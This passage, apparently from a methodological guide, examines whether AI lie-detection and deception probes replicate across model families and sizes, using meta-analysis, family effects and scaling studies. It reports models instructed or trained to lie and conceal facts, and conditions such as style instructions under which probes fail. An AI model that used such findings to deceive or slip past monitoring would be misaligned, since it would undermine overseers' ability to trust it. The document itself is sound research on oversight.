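The multiplier 4.303 comes from the t-distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom, which is 2 for four models. The interval runs from −1.171 to 3.304 on the logit scale, or from 0.24 to 0.96 as an AUROC. Although detection succeeded in all four models, a fifth could have an excellent signal, no signal or a reversed one.

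Testing more models would narrow the prediction interval. If ten models had the same mean and spread as these four, the interval would be 0.49 to 0.90, and it would take about 13 models to bring the lower end above 0.50. Even with an unlimited number of models, it would only narrow to 0.54 to 0.88, because the remaining width comes from real differences between models. Testing more answers per model wouldn't help. With 10,000 lies and 10,000 honest answers per model and the same four AUROCs, the interval would run from 0.21 to 0.97.

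The team should report each model's AUROC as well as the mean, because AUROCs above and below 0.5 can average to about 0.5 even when no model's AUROC is close to that value.

### Why the discovery model is left out

This analysis uses only the replications to test whether the result holds elsewhere, and leaves out the team's original AUROC of 0.90. The team pursued the result because that number was high, and may have chosen its prompts and layer on the same model. The 0.90 is therefore likely to be too high, like the AUROC of a layer picked on test data. Including it would raise the mean from 0.74 to 0.78 and the lower end of the prediction interval from 0.24 to 0.34.

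### How far to trust the intervals

The confidence interval above uses the conventional multiplier of 1.96, which treats τ² as known, but four models give only a rough estimate of it. *Random effects meta‐analysis*, a study of how often such intervals contain the true value, advises against routine use of the conventional method when there are few studies and they differ substantially. In most settings it favours the Hartung-Knapp method, which rescales the standard error by the observed scatter and takes the multiplier from the t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This method widens the team's interval for the mean from 0.64–0.83 to 0.57–0.87.

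The prediction interval is even less certain. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* describes the use of k − 2 degrees of freedom as an ad hoc allowance for the uncertainty in τ². Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, say it has no convincing theoretical basis and note that the default method differs between software packages. The choice matters a lot for four models:

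| Multiplier | Prediction interval for a fifth model |
|---|---|
| t-distribution, k − 2 degrees of freedom | 0.24–0.96 |
| t-distribution, k − 1 degrees of freedom | 0.36–0.94 |
| Normal distribution | 0.51–0.89 |

With the last method, unlike the first, a team could report that the next model will almost certainly have a signal in the expected direction. In simulations by Mátrai and colleagues, the normal version of the interval was too narrow when there were few studies, so the wider intervals are safer.

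Mátrai and colleagues also point out that a 95% prediction interval covers 95% of true values only on average over many analyses. One method they tested achieves this average even with very few studies. But with five studies that differed considerably, 60% of its intervals covered more than 99% of the true values, and a few covered only 20% to 60%. Any single interval may therefore be much too wide or much too narrow.

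With three models, the k − 2 formula has one degree of freedom and a multiplier of 12.7. For the three highest AUROCs in the example, it gives an interval from 0.02 to almost 1, so a team with three replications should list the AUROCs rather than combine them.

### Models are not random or independent draws

All these calculations assume that the team chose its models at random and that their results are independent draws from the overall distribution. Neither is true. As explained earlier, researchers choose models largely for convenience. Trott compares the problem to cognitive science, where English speakers from Western, industrialised countries have long been overrepresented among participants.

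Models are also related, both within a family and across families. Different developers train their models on much of the same public text. Some also train one model on another's outputs, which is called distillation. A Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, for example, belongs partly to both families.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. A shared developer raised the agreement rate by 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture by 7.6 points. On a second leaderboard, one model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between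 them.

Choosing models from different developers doesn't remove the problem. On the second leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by only 2.2 points, but agreement was 13.5 points higher between two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average than between two average models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, which come from three different developers, on 568 forecasting questions. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

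In some comparisons, model family made no visible difference to how similar the models' errors were. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. It warns against using model family names as a measure of diversity, though it compared only a few models.

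These studies correlate models' answers to individual questions, so they are indirect evidence about detectors. The team needs to know whether the AUROCs of related models deviate from the overall mean in the same direction. Two models could make the same mistakes and still differ in how clearly their activations reveal those mistakes.

### Five families or five siblings

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated observations into an equivalent number of independent ones:

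effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

N correlated observations are equivalent to N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, applied this formula to 15 open-weight models that estimated quantities to the nearest order of magnitude. Errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.91 across questions, so 30 answers were equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.59, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič could not detect a higher correlation within model families than between them.

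The same formula applies to AUROCs from related models. If AUROC has a standard deviation of 0.06 between families and 0.04 between models within a family, the correlation between two models from the same family is 0.06² ÷ (0.06² + 0.04²), or 0.69. Five models from one family then give as much information about the overall mean as 1.3 independent models. Ignoring sampling error within each model, the standard error of the mean is 0.063 if the team tests five models from one family and 0.032 if it tests one model from each of five families.

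How much the team gains by testing five families instead of five siblings depends on the correlation between siblings' AUROCs, which may be low for some detectors. In the backdoor study described earlier, two Gemma models had AUROCs on opposite sides of 0.5. With a correlation of 0.1, five siblings would give as much information as 3.6 independent models, and with a correlation of zero, as much as five. Five families are therefore at least as informative as five siblings, unless siblings differ more than unrelated models do.

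With one model per family, the team can't tell whether a difference in AUROC comes from the family or from the particular model. If the team can test ten models, two from each of five families is a good compromise.

### Family-level analysis

A mixed-effects model extends the random-effects analysis to such data by splitting each result into parts:

logit(AUROC) = overall mean + family effect + model effect + sampling error

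The analysis estimates one variance for family effects and another for model effects, and can then give two prediction intervals. The interval for another Llama model starts from the results for the Llama models already tested and allows for variation within the family. The interval for a model from an untested family starts from the overall mean and includes both variances, so it is usually wider. If the team used several datasets, it can add a dataset effect in the same way.

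The estimate of the variance between families depends on the number of families, however many models each one contains. With 30 models from three families, the team would estimate it from three family averages. Treating "family" as a fixed set of categories avoids this estimate, but the conclusions then apply only to the three families tested.

Leave-one-family-out testing is a simpler check. For each family in turn, the team repeats the analysis without that family's models, then compares the prediction with those models' results. If the four invented replications came from four families, the mean AUROC would be 0.78 without the weakest model and 0.71 without the strongest.

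The same approach can test decisions as well as averages. For example, the team could choose a relative layer depth using Llama, Qwen and Mistral, then fit a probe at that depth in Gemma. The first stage must exclude all Gemma models, including differently tuned versions, because otherwise Gemma would influence the choice it is meant to test.

### From one number to 41

*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) repeated a single-model result on 41 open-weight models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Pythia and Qwen families. The original study, published in 2023, tested only text-davinci-002, a closed OpenAI model that is no longer available. The new study isn't about detection and doesn't report AUROCs, but it shows what a distribution of effects adds to a single number.

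In each of the 192 passages, one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it, while the first character is either present or away. The researchers compared the probabilities that a model gave to the old and new locations when completing a sentence such as "John thinks the book is in the". A model that tracks beliefs should favour the old location more when John didn't see the move.

After correction for multiple tests, 14 of the 41 models (34%) showed this sensitivity, all in the expected direction. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, roughly matching the original model, but the average was 56.4%. Treating the original model as typical would therefore have greatly overestimated the others. The share of models with any sensitivity could be higher than 34%, because a test on 192 passages built from 12 scenarios can miss weak effects.

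A second effect varied even more. The original model favoured the old location more after "John thinks" than after "John looks for", whether or not John had seen the move. Across the 41 models, the coefficient averaged −1.6 and ranged from −11.67 to 1.5, with negative values matching the original finding. The median was −1.08, and the human participants' coefficient of −1.02 fell almost exactly in the middle of the distribution. With one model, the researchers could only have said whether its coefficient was larger or smaller than the human one.

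The analysis doesn't fully account for model families. The researchers fitted a mixed-effects model that lets the first effect vary between language models, but it has no family term. For the second effect, they computed a standard error of 0.43 by dividing the standard deviation by √41, as if the models were independent. But their comparison of the models' responses shows strong clustering by family. If the coefficients of any two models in the same family had a correlation of 0.5 and the five families were equal in size, the 41 models would provide about as much information as nine independent ones. The standard error would then be 0.92, and the average of −1.6 would no longer be reliably different from zero.

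## Do results at 7 billion parameters carry over to larger models?

Suppose the team finds AUROCs close to 0.90 on Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These results would be almost no evidence about a 70-billion-parameter model, because the replications changed the model family but kept the size nearly constant.

### Why similar sizes can't reveal an effect of size

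A common way to study size is to fit a straight line to AUROC against the base-10 logarithm of the parameter count. The slope is then the change in AUROC for each tenfold increase in parameters, and its standard error is:

SE(slope) = s ÷ √( Σ(x − x̄)² )

Here x is the logarithm of a model's parameter count, x̄ is the average of these logarithms, and s is the standard deviation of the AUROCs around the line. If s is 0.03, five models with 7, 7, 8, 8 and 9 billion parameters give a standard error of 0.33. A detector that fell from 0.90 at 7 billion parameters to chance at 70 billion would have a slope of −0.40, which is only 1.2 standard errors from zero, so measurements on these five models couldn't rule out even that large a drop. With the same s, five models with 1, 3, 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters give a standard error of 0.02.

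If each size comes from a different family, the slope may reflect differences between families rather than size. Comparing several sizes within one family is better, but the number of layers and the vector length still change with size. The smallest model in the Gemma 3 study below has 26 layers and vectors of 1,152 numbers, while the largest has 62 layers and vectors of 5,376. If a team fits its probe to the same number of examples in both, it has far fewer examples per probe weight in the larger model and more layers to choose from.

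### A claimed power law for evaluation awareness

The boldest claim about size comes from a preprint, *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025). It extends the single-model study by Nguyen and colleagues to models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law. Under a power law, each doubling of the number of parameters multiplies the signal by the same factor.

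The researchers used Nguyen and colleagues' questions about being evaluated to fit a difference-of-means probe at every layer, then applied the probes to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset. For each model, they plotted how far the best layer's AUROC was from 0.5, in either direction. The AUROC of 0.816 that Nguyen and colleagues found for their main probe would be plotted as 0.316, and so would a reversal with an AUROC of 0.184. A rising curve could therefore come from better detection, stronger reversals or both.

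The researchers also chose the best layer on the same 400 prompts, which favours models with more layers. Suppose a model has no real signal and its layers' AUROCs scatter independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The largest distance from 0.5 would average about 0.23 with 26 layers and 0.26 with 62. Neighbouring layers are correlated, so the actual bias is probably smaller, but it always makes the signal appear to grow with model size.

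The evidence for a power law in particular is weak. The preprint gives no exponent or measure of fit, only a smoothed trend line. The distance also can't exceed 0.5, so no power law could continue indefinitely. The abstract refers to 15 models from four families, but only ten are listed: five from Gemma 3, two each from Llama 3.1 and Microsoft's Phi-3, and one from OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Only Gemma has enough sizes to show the shape of a trend, and its 27-billion-parameter model departs from the family's pattern.

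The researchers left Qwen out of the main analysis because its results looked anomalous, which they link to earlier reports that Qwen models were trained on benchmark data. In the appendix, the signal in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters does not rise with size. Contamination may be the reason, but an assessment of whether the trend holds across families should still include Qwen. GPT-OSS-20B had a much higher peak with its default chat template than with two alternatives, so changing the template could move a point on the curve.

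The 37-model study's slope of about 0.07 per tenfold increase in model size doesn't confirm the power law, because it comes from asking models to classify transcripts. That test involved no choice of layer and counted reversals as failures. When the study probed activations on the Situational Awareness Dataset, the highest AUROC came from a model with only 1 billion parameters.

### Deception probes at four sizes

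*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* compares Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. The main dataset pairs 1,000 factual questions with a system prompt telling the model to answer honestly or falsely. After fitting a probe to each model, the researcher added a style instruction to the prompts, such as "answer like a pirate" or "answer in a robotic monotone", and applied the probe without refitting it. Each of the eight styles had 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers.

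A second experiment covered only the 4B and 27B models. It added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The table gives AUROCs, and the averages for both experiments cover those same four test styles.

| Test | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| All eight styles, first experiment | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
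| Four test styles, first experiment | 0.653 | 0.778 | 0.592 | 0.485 |
| Four test styles, second experiment, without style training | – | 0.916 | – | 0.921 |
| Four test styles, second experiment, with style training | – | 0.979 | – | 0.983 |

On the original prompts, AUROC is so close to 1 that any effect of model size would be hard to see. In the first experiment with styles, the probe for the 27B model did no better than chance, but it recovered after style training. The preprint therefore concludes that the decline with size came from narrow training data, not from larger models being harder to probe. According to the preprint, larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, and this overwrites the surface cues that the probe had learned.

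But most of the recovery came without any style training. On the same four styles, the 27B probe trained only on the original prompts had an AUROC of 0.485 in the first experiment and 0.921 in the second. The preprint attributes this difference to the change from layer 27 to layer 34. Training on varied styles added only 0.062. The 4B probe without style training also improved. Its AUROC for the robotic style rose from 0.542 to 0.993, and the preprint doesn't explain why.

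These results leave little support for the claim that larger models are harder to probe. In the second experiment, the 4B and 27B models had almost the same AUROC with or without style training. The 1B and 12B models weren't part of that experiment, so nobody knows whether their low scores would also have disappeared. Layers 27 and 34 both had nearly perfect AUROC on the original prompts, so a team that used those scores to choose between them would have had no warning of a problem.

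The near-perfect scores may not reflect lying at any model size. Between 29% and 41% of the responses labelled deceptive still contained the correct answer, and the probes for the 4B and 27B models detected these responses as well as they detected successful lies. The probes were therefore probably responding to the instruction to lie.

Size also affected transfer between kinds of deception. A probe trained on role-play and tested on answers that contradicted the model's estimated beliefs had an AUROC of 0.797 at 1B, 0.854 at 4B, 0.433 at 12B and 0.222 at 27B. A team that relied on the 4B result would have expected the probe to work at 27B, where it ranked answers in the wrong order more often than not. Reporting only the distance from 0.5 would hide this reversal, because the distance is 0.278 at 27B and 0.297 at 1B.

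### Hallucination detection in three Qwen models

In the preprint *DRIFT*, Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on activations from a model's middle layer to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. Across Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, AUROC stayed about the same on WebQuestions, a set of open questions about people, places and other entities, but rose with model size on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of professional and academic knowledge.

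They also report a gain of 12.7 points between the 7B and 32B models on MMLU-Pro, but in a different measure, the area under the rejection–accuracy curve. To draw this curve, researchers discard the answers with the lowest confidence step by step and record the accuracy of those that remain. If the confidence scores were random, discarding answers wouldn't change the accuracy on average, so the area would equal the model's overall accuracy. A more accurate model therefore gets a larger area even if the detector is useless. The 7B model answered 36.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and a larger model would normally do better, so some of the gain probably comes from higher accuracy rather than better detection.

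Lucky guesses could also explain part of the rise in AUROC. Suppose each question has ten options and a model guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. About 19% of the correct answers from a model with 36.6% accuracy would then be guesses, compared with 9% for a model with 55% accuracy. If the activations behind a lucky guess look like those behind a wrong answer, a detector that separates known answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95 would score 0.86 on the weaker model and 0.91 on the stronger one. Lucky guesses are much rarer on open questions, which fits the flat result on WebQuestions. Bhatnagar and colleagues haven't tested this explanation.

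Bhatnagar and colleagues expect their method to work even better on models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They are extrapolating from three model sizes that span less than a fivefold range, and AUROC rose with model size on only one of the two datasets.

### Detecting text from larger models

A model's size can also affect whether a detector can tell its text from human writing. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers only on how predictable a text is to a fixed reference model and how varied its word sequences are. They regressed AUROC on the logarithm of the generating model's parameter count, controlling for model family, dataset and decoding strategy (the rule for picking each token from the model's probabilities).

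| Models | Slope | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| All four families | −0.021 | 0.017 |
| GPT-2 | −0.052 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2 | −0.020 | 0.229 |
| Mamba | −0.013 | 0.108 |
| RWKV | 0.000 | 0.468 |

Text from larger models was slightly harder to detect overall, but only GPT-2 showed a significant effect on its own. Size may also have had an effect in the other families. Qwen2's slope is almost identical to the pooled slope and isn't significant only because it is estimated less precisely. The preprint doesn't state the base of the logarithm, so the pooled slope could mean that AUROC drops by either 0.021 or 0.048 for each tenfold increase in model size.

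Both drops are modest compared with other influences on AUROC. In the study's main comparison, the average AUROC for four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.965 for DeepSeek to 0.993 for Llama 3.1. Sampling from the 15 most probable tokens instead of always taking the most probable one lowered AUROC from 0.988 to 0.924. A team that compared a small model and a large one at different decoding settings could easily mistake the effect of the settings for an effect of size.

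### Lie detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues covered the widest range of sizes, prompting 31 models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters to lie. The rank correlations between each detector's balanced accuracy and the models' scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which ranks models by capability, were between 0.41 and 0.71. But a more capable model isn't always larger. Qwen3.5-4B scores 27 on the index and the older Llama-3.3-70B scores 14, and a probe built by Apollo Research's method also did better on the smaller model (0.89 compared with 0.84).

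The table compares models of different sizes within the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 series. It gives the balanced accuracy of three detectors: the Apollo-style probe, a probe applied while the model answers whether it has just lied, and a classifier that uses the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" to 50 unrelated questions.

| Model | Apollo-style probe | "Did you lie?" probe | Unrelated questions |
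|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.94 |

In Gemma 4, the Apollo-style probe improves steadily with size, while the "Did you lie?" probe does worst on the largest model. In Qwen3, the Apollo-style probe improves up to 14B parameters, does about as well at 30B, and drops back to its 8B level at 32B. Whether detection improves with size therefore depends on the detector, the model family and the range of sizes. Model size can also be ambiguous, since the 26B Gemma model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and the 30B Qwen model only about 3 billion.

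Some of these differences may come from the thresholds rather than the signal. Cooney and colleagues set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary responses. If few lies exceed that threshold, balanced accuracy is low even when the probe usually scores lies higher than honest responses. For example, on the 13 models they trained to conceal something, the Apollo-style probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, but its AUROC was 0.75.

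Those 13 models can't show whether trained lies get easier to detect with size, because all of them have 27 billion parameters. Cooney and colleagues call this an open question. To separate the effect of training from the effect of the lie's subject, they instructed the ordinary Qwen3.5-27B to hide that it knew the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 on these lies and 0.95 on the same model's lies about trivia. That difference is larger than the probe's range across the models prompted to lie about trivia, from 0.64 to 0.95. The "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 on the instructed lies about gender, so its weaker results on the trained models probably come from the training.

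### Closed models

Outsiders can probe even very large models if the developer publishes the parameters. Cooney and colleagues fitted probes to Kimi-K2.6, a published model with about a trillion parameters. Outsiders can't record the activations of closed models such as Claude or Gemini, whatever their size. They often don't know the parameter counts either, so they can't place these models on a curve of AUROC against size.

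Developers can run such tests themselves. Cooney and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who found that Apollo-style probes performed poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. We can't tell from one model whether its size, its capability or something else about its training caused the poor performance, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement because the model is closed.

The alternative is a detector that needs only text. Garcés Arias and colleagues' classifiers separated the text of GPT-3.5-turbo and Claude 3 Haiku from human writing with AUROCs above 0.98, although the researchers had to use the decoding settings that the developers' interfaces supplied. This result doesn't help the team in the running example, whose probe is meant to detect lies from activations. The team can repeat its procedure on open-weight models of 70 billion parameters or more if it has the hardware, but only the developer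 of a closed model can repeat it on that model.
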